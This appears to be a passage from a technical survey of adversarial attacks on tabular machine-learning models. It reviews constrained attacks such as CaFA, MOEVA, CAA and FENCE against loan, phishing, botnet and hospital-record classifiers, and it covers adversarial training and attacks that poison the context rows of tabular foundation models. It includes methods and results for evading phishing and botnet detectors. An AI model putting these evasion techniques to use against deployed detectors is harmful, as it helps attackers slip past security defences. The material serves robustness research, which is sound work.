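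They also avoided features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent. The instalment rule, which ordinary PGD could not satisfy for a single Lending Club record, therefore never arises in their experiment. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested a related graph search, BF*, on Lending Club with the rules enforced and changes limited by distance. BF* left TabTransformer at 61.1% and RLN at 38.9%, far above CAA's results, though it did slightly better than CAA against STG. These results are little evidence about the idea of costs, because the test assigned no costs to the changes, but they do show that changing one feature at a time works less well when features have to change together.

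Distance is also a flawed measure of what an attacker can do. If every column runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move income across half its range, which could be a large and conspicuous change, but forbids any switch of category in a one-hot block, even one that costs ten cents in practice. *TabularBench* keeps the standard L2 norm, citing the fact that researchers have not tested any of the proposed measures of imperceptibility against human judgement.

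A fixed distance limit lets researchers compare models on equal terms. RLN's drop from 68.3% to zero shows that valid records the model misclassifies lie very close to ones it classifies correctly. It does not show that an applicant could produce those records or would profit from doing so. A price list addresses both questions directly, but the results depend on how accurate the prices are.

Neither limit determines whether the loan is still a bad one after the change. A borrower who asks for a smaller loan or really earns more may be more likely to repay, but one who transfers a car into their name for a week is not. Lending Club's records cover only the original loans, so they can't show how a borrower would have handled the altered one.

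The rules and the prices could be used together. MOEVA minimises three separate numbers, one of which is distance, and its designers say their methods can use other measures in place of distance. A sum of prices could therefore replace it without any change to the rules.

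## Phishing pages: constraints learned from data

An expert can write down how a loan's instalment follows from its amount, but for most tables nobody has listed all the rules the data follow. Some rules hold only because of how a program computes the columns, as in phishing detection. A phishing page imitates a legitimate website to steal visitors' passwords, and a detector classifies it from features of its address and code, such as the length of the address or the share of links that lead to other sites. The attacker writes the page and can change nearly all of these features, but they still depend on one another.

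*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature vector that no page could produce, in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each value is possible alone, but a detector computes both from the same links, and an empty link can't lead to another site. An attack that ends at this vector is therefore useless to a phisher. CaFA, short for "cost-aware feasible attack", uses real records to learn rules that exclude such combinations, instead of relying on someone to write them.

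### Learning rules by elimination

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, had already learned rules from data with an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that any real record breaks. Suppose a table has two yes/no features, and every real record has either both or neither. There are four candidate rules:

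- x₁ or x₂
- x₁ or not x₂
- not x₁ or x₂
- not x₁ or not x₂

A record with neither feature eliminates the first rule, and a record with both eliminates the last. Together, the two remaining rules require the features to be either both present or both absent. The algorithm needs no examples of invalid records, which public datasets rarely contain.

Sheatsley and colleagues used the simplest form of rule, which names one value for each feature and requires a record to match at least one of them. They chose this form to model an attacker with as much freedom as possible, and it accepts many impossible records. In an example from their paper, one feature takes the values A to D, another takes 1 to 4, and the only real combinations are A4, B4, C4 and D1. The only rule of this form that fits all four is "D or 4". It accepts seven of the 16 possible pairings, including D2, D3 and D4, which never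 occur. Rules that name more values are stricter, and the strictest accept only exact copies of the training records.

The method has two other weaknesses. One malformed record can make the algorithm discard a useful rule. The algorithm also needs discrete values, so continuous features have to be sorted into bins. The rules then miss any change that stays within one bin, as small adversarial changes often do.

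### Denial constraints

CaFA uses denial constraints, a tool from database research. A denial constraint is a set of statements that cannot all be true at once. In CaFA, each statement compares one feature in two records. For a table of bank customers, a constraint might rule out two customers having the same number of earlier marketing contacts but different results from the last campaign.

The program checks an attacked record by comparing it with a stored real one, which amounts to applying an ordinary rule with fixed values. If the stored customer had no earlier contacts and a result of "unknown", the constraint forbids any record that combines no earlier contacts with a different result.

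The mining program, FastADC, tolerates exceptions, and Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed each constraint a violation rate of up to 1%. Two customers with one earlier contact each may well have had different results, but a constraint that forbids this can still be kept if such pairs are rare. The tolerance prevents a few odd records from disqualifying a rule, but it also means that some mined constraints reject genuine records.

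The researchers therefore scored each set of constraints in two ways. *Completeness* is the share of real test records that satisfy every constraint in the set. *Soundness* should be the extent to which the set rejects impossible records, but nobody has a list of all impossible records. As a substitute, the researchers took "golden" rules that people had written by hand, altered real records to break one of these rules at a time, and counted how many of the altered records the mined set rejected. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. These are the results for the bank data:

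| Constraint set | Number of constraints | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

Valiant's constraints accepted almost every real record but missed about 92% of the deliberate violations. The largest set of denial constraints caught every violation but rejected most real customer records.

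The soundness score depends on the quality of the golden rules. The bank data had four, one of which requires every student to be single and no older than 35. This holds for 99.8% of the customers in the dataset, but a married student of 40 can exist, so the rule concerns plausibility more than feasibility. The chosen denial sets also reject some genuine records: 4.6% of the test pages in the phishing data, 11.7% of the bank customers and 15.3% of the people in the census dataset Adult.

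### CaFA's three stages

CaFA mines the constraints once, in advance. It then attacks each record without using them, and finally repairs the result.

1. *Mining.* FastADC finds the denial constraints. The program ranks them by brevity, by support in the data and by how often real records break them. It keeps the best 5,000, each paired with the stored record that makes it easiest for real data to satisfy.
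2. *Perturbation.* An attack called TabPGD looks for a nearby record that the model misclassifies, while keeping each feature's type and range valid.
3. *Projection.* A solver changes some features so that the record obeys the mined constraints.

TabPGD differs from ordinary PGD in the size of its steps. Its update is

x ← x + α · R ⊙ sign(∇ₓL),

where R holds the range of each feature and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. A feature that runs from 0 to 300 therefore moves 300 times as far per step as one that runs from 0 to 1. The total change is limited to one thirtieth of the range, which is 10 for the wider feature. TabPGD rounds whole-number features after each step.

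For a categorical feature, TabPGD adds up each category's gradient over all rounds so far and selects the category with the largest total, so the record always contains exactly one valid category. A category that raises the loss a little in every round can therefore replace the original. The limit of one thirtieth does not apply to these switches.

An optional extension to TabPGD reduces the number of changed features. After each successful run, it scores every feature by multiplying its change by its gradient and dividing by its range. It then freezes the lowest-scoring feature at its original value and runs TabPGD again, repeating until the attack fails or reaches 30 runs. On the phishing data, this cut the average number of changed features in successful attacks from 5.5 to 3.1 out of ten.

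The solver then has to repair the record without undoing the attack. CaFA keeps most features fixed and frees those whose current values satisfy the fewest constraints. It uses a binary search to find the smallest number it must free, up to half of all features. The solver doesn't check the model's output, so the model may classify a repaired record correctly again. With the extension on, repair raised the share of phishing records that satisfied the constraints from 49.6% to 93.3%, but lowered the share that the model misclassified from 94.0% to 63.5%. The share that satisfied the constraints and were misclassified rose from 47.4% to 58.5%.

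Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA and earlier attacks on a neural network with five hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of records that both satisfied the denial constraints and were misclassified. Every attack in the table had access to the constraints.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| CaFA, changing fewer features | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
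| MOEVA | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| CPGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |

CaFA did best on all three datasets, and it also beat MOEVA on TabNet models. It also made smaller changes. On the phishing data, the largest change to a numerical feature averaged 2% of its range for CaFA with fewer features, against 20% for MOEVA. However, the success rate is calculated over all test records, including those that the model misclassifies without any attack. These make up 11.0% of the bank data, so the scores of CPGD and MOEVA there do not show that either attack had any effect.

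### Do constraints make a model safer?

Sheatsley and colleagues have published both answers to the question of whether constraints make a domain robust. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) attacked network intrusion detection systems, using rules about which values can occur together under each network protocol. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, and about half the time when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features. They concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust.

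Sheatsley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2021 paper, which used Valiant's algorithm to learn constraints from network and phishing data. Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced violated these constraints. The researchers then tried to repair the records with a solver that could change up to 20% of a record's features. The solver failed on about 40% of the phishing records, and the model classified many of the repaired ones correctly. Enforcing the constraints restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

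Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing test with Valiant's constraints in place of their own. The first two rows below are their attacks, and the fourth is their attempt to reproduce the earlier PGD attack, which had no public code. CSP, the other attack from 2021, changes the single most influential feature in each round.

| Attack | Obeyed the rules before repair | Obeyed them after repair | Obeyed them and misled the model |
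|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 77.7% | 100% | 87.6% |
| PGD with tuned settings | 3.3% | 100% | 67.1% |
| PGD, as reported in 2021 | 25.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| PGD, reproduced | 2.8% | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| CSP, as reported in 2021 | 80.0% | 100% | 60.0% |

CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% for the earlier attacks. Most of its records needed no repair, because it takes steps suited to each feature and changes few features. When a record did need repair, CaFA let as few features as possible change, so the model was more likely to still misclassify the result. Part of the gain came from better settings, since ordinary PGD also passed 60% after tuning.

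Some of the difference comes from how the attacks were tested. The 2021 paper counted a record that the solver couldn't repair as correctly classified, so every failed repair made the model look more robust. CaFA's solver could also free up to half of the features, compared with the earlier limit of 20%. The two teams sorted continuous values into bins differently, which produces different rules. The reproduced attack scored far below the original, which also suggests that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

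Constraints can only remove options from the attacker, so the disagreement is about how much protection they give, and a weak attack will make that protection look greater than it is. The 87.6% shows that many misleading records satisfy Valiant's rules, but those rules are loose. Stricter rules had a much larger effect in CaFA's experiments. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time against a set of denial constraints with an F1 score of 13%, but only about 30% of the time against a set with a score of 80%.

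That fall in the success rate is the best evidence that realistic constraints protect a model. It measures the protection imperfectly, because a better solver might recover some of the lost attacks and the stricter constraints also reject some records that could exist. A model is still seriously vulnerable when an attack succeeds on roughly three in ten records.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used CaFA to attack neural networks and kernel machines on the adult, phishing and bank datasets. Kernel machines classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. From these tests and a larger set on images, Yadav and colleagues concluded that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks, even without adversarial training.

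### Turning feature changes back into real pages

To test whether an attacker could produce real pages matching records that obey the mined constraints, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 recent phishing pages from the public archive PhishTank, all of which their neural network had detected. They ran the attacks on the pages' features and then tried to edit each page by hand to match the result.

The best version of the attack produced working pages that evaded the detector in six of the 11 cases (about 55%). The edited pages looked the same to a visitor. Ordinary PGD and PGD with Valiant's constraints both did worse. Limiting the size and number of changes made the editing easier, because the researchers had fewer parts of the page to alter.

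Although the denial constraints had scored well against the golden rules, they brought no practical improvement here. The version of CaFA that changed few features and skipped the final repair did at least as well as the full system. FastADC had found coarse rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of link, so some repaired records still described impossible pages.

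With six successes on eleven pages, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under a quarter to over four fifths. The attacker also knew the whole model, which used only ten features, and the researchers wrote their own program to extract those features because the original dataset came without one. The test did not include other checks, such as rules written by experts, that may run alongside a detector in use.

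### Attacks inside an autoencoder

Another way to learn what real records look like is to train a model to generate them. A variational autoencoder does this with two neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from that code. Training arranges the codes so that nearby ones decode to similar, realistic records.

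*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* makes its changes to this code, an approach that researchers had already used on images and time series. The attack encodes a record as z, which has eight or 16 numbers depending on the dataset, and looks for a small change δ that minimises

λ · max(s_y − s_other, 0) + ‖δ‖².

Here s_y is the classifier's score for the correct class after the decoder rebuilds a record from z + δ, and s_other is the highest score among the other classes. The first term falls to zero once the correct class no longer leads. The second keeps the new code close to the original, and λ balances the two. In each round, the program decodes the altered code, computes both terms and adjusts δ by following the gradient. The decoder outputs one valid category for each categorical feature, so no feature is left partway between categories.

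The paper reports the in-distribution success rate, which is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of attacked records that are not statistical outliers. A record counts as an outlier if its latent code lies far from the average code, taking into account how the training records' codes vary. On the phishing data, the attack misled a neural network on 98.0% of pages and 17.8% of the attacked pages were outliers, so the in-distribution success rate was 0.980 × 0.822, or 80.6%. The table compares the attack with PGD on the same type of model (all values are percentages).

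| Dataset | PGD: success | PGD: in-distribution success | Autoencoder: success | Autoencoder: in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 96.8 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 80.6 |
| Adult | 95.8 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 42.6 |
| Forest cover | 95.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 56.7 |
| Electricity prices | 62.6 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 85.4 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 |
| German credit | 89.5 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

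This phishing dataset is larger than CaFA's, with 86 features instead of ten, so the two attacks' scores are not comparable.

The autoencoder attack failed on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records. That was too few to train a good autoencoder, and the decoder restored only 74% of the categories correctly. Training went well on the phishing data, but decoder errors still affected the attack. The decoder restored 95.5% of the 29 categorical features correctly, so it changes about 1.3 of them per page on average before the attack begins. An attacker would have to reproduce those accidental changes too.

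The new measure also favours the method, because the attack keeps its changes small in the same latent space that the paper uses to judge whether a record is normal. PGD was given a large budget of 0.5 and might have produced fewer outliers with a smaller one. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of records that are both misclassified and normal only if outliers are equally common among successes and failures. For Adult, the success and outlier rates are consistent with any true share between 34.5% and 51%.

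Another problem is that the printed formula for outliers compares the distance with a statistical cut-off meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent numbers, a 95% test should flag any distance above about 5.1, but the formula sets the limit at 26.3. If the experiments followed it, they accepted codes up to about five times too far from the average.

Small changes to a latent code can alter many features at once. On the Adult census dataset, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. Penalizing the total size of the changes cut its success rate from 51% to 29%, but the attack still changed an average of 4.6 features. CaFA, which freezes features directly, changed an average of 3.2 of 13 features in its successful attacks on the same dataset.

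More importantly, the paper tests realism only statistically and doesn't check any hard rules. A record can look normal overall and still break a rule. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) checked for rule violations in records that TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, had generated from scratch. It found that 10.3% of web addresses, 10.3% of Lending Club loans, 44.9% of home-equity credit records and 100% of house records broke at least one rule. In hospital data, *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that another generator often produced patients whose highest haemoglobin level was below their lowest. Both papers add a layer that corrects each record as the generator produces it. This removes every violation of the listed rules, but someone still has to supply the list.

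Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues tested a correcting layer in attacks in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024). They trained four generators, including TVAE, to turn a record directly into an adversarial one, and counted only results that obeyed the rules. Adding the layer after training improved the success rate in 38 of 48 comparisons. On the home-equity data, it raised the success rate of the best generator, WGAN, against one model from 31% to 93%.

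TVAE gained much less, and its success rate against phishing detectors stayed at or below 1% with the layer, lower than the detectors' ordinary error rates of 4% to 9%. TVAE's failure doesn't show that the latent-space method would fail under the same rules, because these generators produce an attack in one pass, while the latent-space method searches separately for each record. MOEVA, which searches the features directly, had the highest success rate in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and model.

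## Botnet traffic: whether unrealistic attacks are a good enough test

Researchers can write down most of the rules in botnet data in advance, because they follow from how a program adds up network connections, whereas many of the rules in phishing data had to be mined from examples. A botnet is a group of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The criminal can make an infected computer send extra traffic but can't edit the detector's records, so a realistic attack can change those records only by adding traffic. Such attacks take far more work to build than PGD, so researchers have tested whether easier, unrealistic attacks can replace them.

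### From connections to features

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked detectors trained on CTU-13, a public collection of normal and botnet traffic from a Czech university. Zeek, a monitoring program, writes one log entry per connection, with its time, addresses, port, duration, and the packets and bytes sent each way. A port is a number that identifies a type of service, such as 443 for encrypted web pages.

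The detector classifies a computer on the university network as infected or uninfected. For each of 17 common ports, a program groups the computer's connections over one minute and records totals, minimums and maximums. This produces 756 features, of which an attacker can influence 432.

Suppose a computer makes two connections on port 443 in one minute, sending 500 bytes in the first and 700 in the second. The total is 1,200 bytes, the minimum 500 and the maximum 700. A third connection that sends 2,000 bytes raises the total to 3,200 and the maximum to 2,000, and also increases the number of connections, the number of packets and the total duration. An ordinary gradient step might raise the total to 3,200 without changing the other features. No traffic could produce that record, because two connections of at most 700 bytes each can't total more than 1,400.

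### Changing a whole family of features

FENCE avoids such records by grouping dependent features into families and updating each family together. In the botnet data, each port has its own family. One round runs as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient of the model's "malicious" score and selects the editable feature with the largest gradient.
2. It adds a fixed number of connections on that feature's port.
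3. It changes the number of packets sent in those connections in the direction that lowers the score.
4. It recalculates the port's bytes, durations, minimums and maximums to match, within limits such as 1,500 bytes per packet.
5. If the record is now too far from the original, it halves the change in packets and repeats the recalculation.

The rounds continue until the model classifies the computer as benign or the program reaches its limit. The program then writes the log entries that the new connections would create. These connections go to an outside server the attacker controls. Because FENCE only adds traffic, the malware can keep operating as before.

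Chernikova and Oprea's best detector caught 397 of 407 infected cases in a recording kept out of training. The FENCE attack evaded the detector 99% of the time at an L2 distance of 16. At a distance of 12, the chance that the detector rated a random infected case as more suspicious than a random normal one fell from 98% to 12%. In one example, 12 extra connections on port 443 were enough to evade detection. The sample log entry shows 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each.

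Chernikova and Oprea also tried running a standard attack and then repairing the records, this time against a detector of malicious web domains. Before repair, the attack succeeded 98% of the time but produced impossible records. In one, a single computer had contacted the domain 233.56 times, yet the average per computer was 59.94. After repair, only two of the 412 records still misled the detector. FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of the same records. Adversarial training with FENCE's examples cut FENCE's success rate to 16.5%.

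A consistent record can still be impractical to produce. One of FENCE's successful examples raised a domain's registration age about tenfold, so the attacker would have to register the domain and then wait. In the botnet experiment, the researchers generated log entries but did not send the traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial networks, argues that success rates in feature space overestimate what an attacker can achieve with real traffic because of the side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues described.

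Researchers also disagree about what the attacker controls. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) changes five basic features and recalculates the rest, much as FENCE does, but the five include the packets and bytes that come back from the other computer. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) rules out changing returned traffic, on the grounds that an attacker controls what its own host sends but not how the victim answers. The right assumption depends on the traffic, because the attacker controls both ends of the connection when a bot talks to its owner's server but only the bot's end when it attacks someone else's.

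### An attack that changed nothing

Simonetto and colleagues used the same 756 features to test CAA, which combines the gradient attack CAPGD with the genetic search MOEVA. They wrote 360 linear constraints for the data. Some prevent the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and others set physical limits such as the maximum packet size. The table gives the percentage of botnet cases that each model still caught. The last three columns show CAA with different numbers of search rounds; the standard setting is 100.

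| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA, 100 rounds | CAA, 200 rounds | CAA, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CAPGD had no effect on any of the five models, and giving CAA's gradient stage 100 rounds instead of ten did not help. Testing with this attack alone would have made all five detectors look robust. The standard search defeated TabNet completely and cut VIME to 40.8%. RLN still looked robust after the standard search, but it caught nothing when the search ran ten times as long.

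A high score under attack can therefore mean that the attack was weak. Researchers can check this by increasing the attack's budget until the score stops changing. The scores for TabTransformer and STG stopped changing as the search got longer, though TabTransformer's fell to 86.5% when the researchers allowed perturbations ten times as large. STG may have learned to rely on features that the attacker can't change, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

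CAPGD likely failed because it can repair a record only where a rule fixes a feature's exact value. FENCE also follows gradients, so they can be useful on this data, but it takes only steps that keep the whole family of related features consistent. The two studies used different models and measured distance differently, so their success rates are not comparable.

### Training on cheap attacks

Unrealistic attacks are still common in security research. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) used five attacks on phishing and network data without enforcing any rules to keep the altered records realistic, and acknowledges that no real traffic could produce some of them. One reason for using unrealistic attacks is that they are faster. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) measured the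 average time needed to make one adversarial example. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack PGD took 0.12 seconds and the realistic attack FENCE took 0.95. For malicious Windows programs, PGD took 0.002 seconds, while a realistic attack took 45.3 because it had to run each altered program in an isolated machine to check that it still worked. These differences matter because adversarial training needs thousands of examples.

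The researchers asked whether a model trained on cheap examples would resist realistic attacks. They compared them on three tasks:

- *Text classification.* The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The cheap one, DeepWordBug, replaces letters within words. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.
- *Botnet detection.* The realistic attack was FENCE and the cheap one was PGD. Every FENCE example satisfied the constraints, and no PGD example did.
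- *Malware detection.* The realistic attack, AIMED, edits a program file with a genetic search. The cheap ones were PGD and MOEVA, which change only the 24,222 features that describe the file. MOEVA's examples obeyed the written rules, but nothing guaranteed that a working program could have those features.

For each task, the researchers trained one model normally, one with unrealistic adversarial examples, and one with the same number of realistic examples. They then tested all three against the realistic attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. For malware, the unrealistic attack is PGD.

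| Task | Normal training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News topics | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Neris botnet | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Training on unrealistic examples protected botnet detectors as well as training on realistic ones. It helped text classifiers a little and malware detectors hardly at all, and using four times as many unrealistic examples brought no further benefit for either. On malware, MOEVA's examples did no better than PGD's, even though they satisfied the domain constraints, and robust accuracy was 75.75%.

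As with the loan models, the botnet detectors' 100% scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. The researchers measured performance on ordinary traffic with a ranking score that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so their figures don't rule out many false alarms. After PGD training, the Rbot detector ranked a random infected case above a random normal one only 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Neris detector did so 97.3% of the time, which makes its result the most convincing of the three.

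### Why the results differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the examples by the direction of their perturbations, their "aggressiveness", and which features changed. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Aggressiveness is the distance from the original input to the attacked one, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest real example that the model correctly puts in the target class.

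For malware, the low-compute perturbations had a similarity of only 0.39 to AIMED's. Their average aggressiveness was at most 0.02, against 42.26 for AIMED, so training on them did not prepare the model for much larger changes in other directions. For botnets, PGD and FENCE had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, and both changed the same feature most, the bytes sent on port 443. PGD also changed every other editable feature slightly, which made its records impossible, but it still exposed the model to the weakness that FENCE exploited.

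Botnet training worked better than text training, and the variety of the attack examples explains this better than their direction or size. TextFooler's examples were much more widely spread than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so training on DeepWordBug left many weak points uncovered. The botnet attacks mostly relied on one weak point. DeepWordBug's similarity in direction to TextFooler was 0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets that the researchers analysed, about the same as in the botnet data. The two text attacks were almost equally aggressive, whereas on Neris, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD did.

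The malware figure of 42.26 also needs some caution. The paper gives MOEVA an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629.34, which is impossible for a few thousand non-negative values. If that standard deviation belongs to AIMED, whose printed standard deviation is zero, a few extreme programs may account for much of AIMED's average. The three tasks also used different model types and training procedures. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the PGD examples came from a substitute neural network.

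The CTU experiments by Simonetto and colleagues provide a second test. Adversarial training with PGD raised VIME's robust accuracy under CAA from 40.8% to 94.0%. However, the attack used the standard 100 search rounds, at which the undefended RLN also scored 94.0% before a longer search reduced it to zero. After the same training, TabNet caught only 0.2% of botnet cases even without an attack.

Unrealistic adversarial examples take little compute to generate and are worth trying in training, but testing whether they worked still requires a realistic attack. For malware, *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that the training examples, too, should be generated from real programs, because feature changes are hard to turn back into working software.

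### Models that read their training data at run time

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context, along with the row to classify, and the model predicts from those examples without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known examples.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL on Lending Club loans, phishing addresses and intensive-care records. They left out the CTU data because its 756 features exceed the models' limit of 500. The table gives the percentage of the critical class (bad loans, phishing addresses and patients who died) that each model caught before and after CAA.

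| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. The choice of attack again made a large difference. Under CAPGD alone, TabICL still detected 82.9% of phishing addresses, four times as many as under CAA.

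An attacker doesn't need access to the model itself. Djilani and colleagues made loan records to mislead VIME, and the same records cut TabPFNv2's score to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did. Foundation models are also convenient stand-ins for the target model when creating attacks, because they need only some labelled rows and no training. Intensive-care records made with TabICL cut XGBoost's score from 80.4% to 56.7%. Keeping the context secret gives some protection. When the attacker had only a tenth of the rows in TabPFNv2's loan context, the model detected 46.0% of bad loans, compared with 9.2% when the attacker had all of them.

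The researchers tried two defences. Ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the model's weights, gave small and inconsistent gains. The other defence changes the labelled rows that the model uses as context. It splits these rows into five parts, attacks one part while the model uses the other four as context, and puts the attacked rows back with their correct labels. It does this for each part in turn, for up to 20 passes. Each attack starts from the original row, so the accumulated changes can't exceed the perturbation budget.

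They made the attacked rows with either CAPGD, which is cheap, or CAA. The table gives TabPFNv2's robust accuracy under both attacks.

| Attack used to build the context | Loans: CAPGD | Loans: CAA | Phishing: CAPGD | Phishing: CAA | Intensive care: CAPGD | Intensive care: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 9.0 | 47.6 | 25.2 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| CAPGD | 42.0 | 14.7 | 94.7 | 25.9 | 63.7 | 42.5 |
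| CAA | 49.3 | 41.2 | 96.1 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 51.5 |

On phishing, the CAPGD-based defence looked almost perfect when tested against CAPGD itself, but it added less than one percentage point against CAA. CAPGD follows the data's rules, so the problem here was that the attack was too weak, not that it was unrealistic. Even the context built with CAA did not match the best specialised models after adversarial training, which were TabTransformer on loans (69.9%) and STG on phishing (89.8%).

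### Foundation models on network traffic

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared the newer TabPFN-2.5 with TabICL and XGBoost on two network datasets that fit within the models' limits. CIC-IDS2017 contains several kinds of attack traffic, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices infected by two botnets. Each model had 2,000 labelled rows to work from.

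The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate each model's probabilities, ran a PGD-type attack on the imitation for 50 steps and tested the resulting inputs on the original model. They also tested random noise with the same L∞ budget, to separate the effect of a deliberate attack from the model's general fragility. On N-BaIoT, the attack's success rate was higher than the noise's by up to 54.3 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5, 52.0 for XGBoost and 51.4 for TabICL. On CIC-IDS2017, the gap for TabICL was 35.1 points at the smallest budget but only 0.6 at the largest.

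These results don't show that an attacker could produce the altered traffic, because the attack could change every feature, including ones that depend on the victim, without keeping related features consistent. The researchers call the result a weakness in "model space" and say that their largest budget, 0.5 standard deviations per feature, may be unrealistic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses 0.5 only as a stress test on a corrected version of the same CIC-IDS2017 data. On that paper's logarithmic scale, a budget of 0.5 lets a typical feature increase roughly fivefold, whereas 0.2 lets it double.

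An attacker can also manipulate the context, where realism made a much larger difference. Nassiri and colleagues put an artificial pattern into ten of the 2,000 context rows from CIC-IDS2017 and labelled those rows as benign. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious rows with the pattern as benign, and TabICL did so for 99.7%. A simple range check might catch this pattern, because it set features to ten standard deviations above their average. When the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context, filling up to 20% of it with rows close to the opposite class did no systematic harm. The study tested only this selection method, so another might work better.

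## Hospital records: when a changed value describes a different patient

When an attacker changes a value in a hospital record, the correct label for the altered record is often in doubt. Suppose a model predicts from a patient's blood tests that the patient will die in intensive care, and an attacker changes one result until the model predicts survival. A patient who really had that result might well survive, so the new prediction could be correct for the altered record. The label of an altered botnet traffic record is not in doubt, because the computer stays infected however much extra traffic it sends.

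### Grids, codes and gaps

Models take hospital records as input in two main forms. One is a grid with a row for each measurement, such as heart rate or blood sodium, and a column for each hour. The other is a sequence of visits, each with a set of diagnosis codes from a standard list such as ICD-9, which gives every disease and symptom a number. A patient may have dozens of visits with four or five codes each, and one dataset can contain more than 8,000 different codes.

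Grids have many gaps, because a monitor tracks the heart rate constantly but a laboratory measures sodium only when a doctor orders the test. Developers fill the gaps before giving the data to the model. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues used the patient's most recent reading, or a normal value if there was none, and marked which values were measured. The model in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) also receives a flag with each vital sign showing whether staff measured it.

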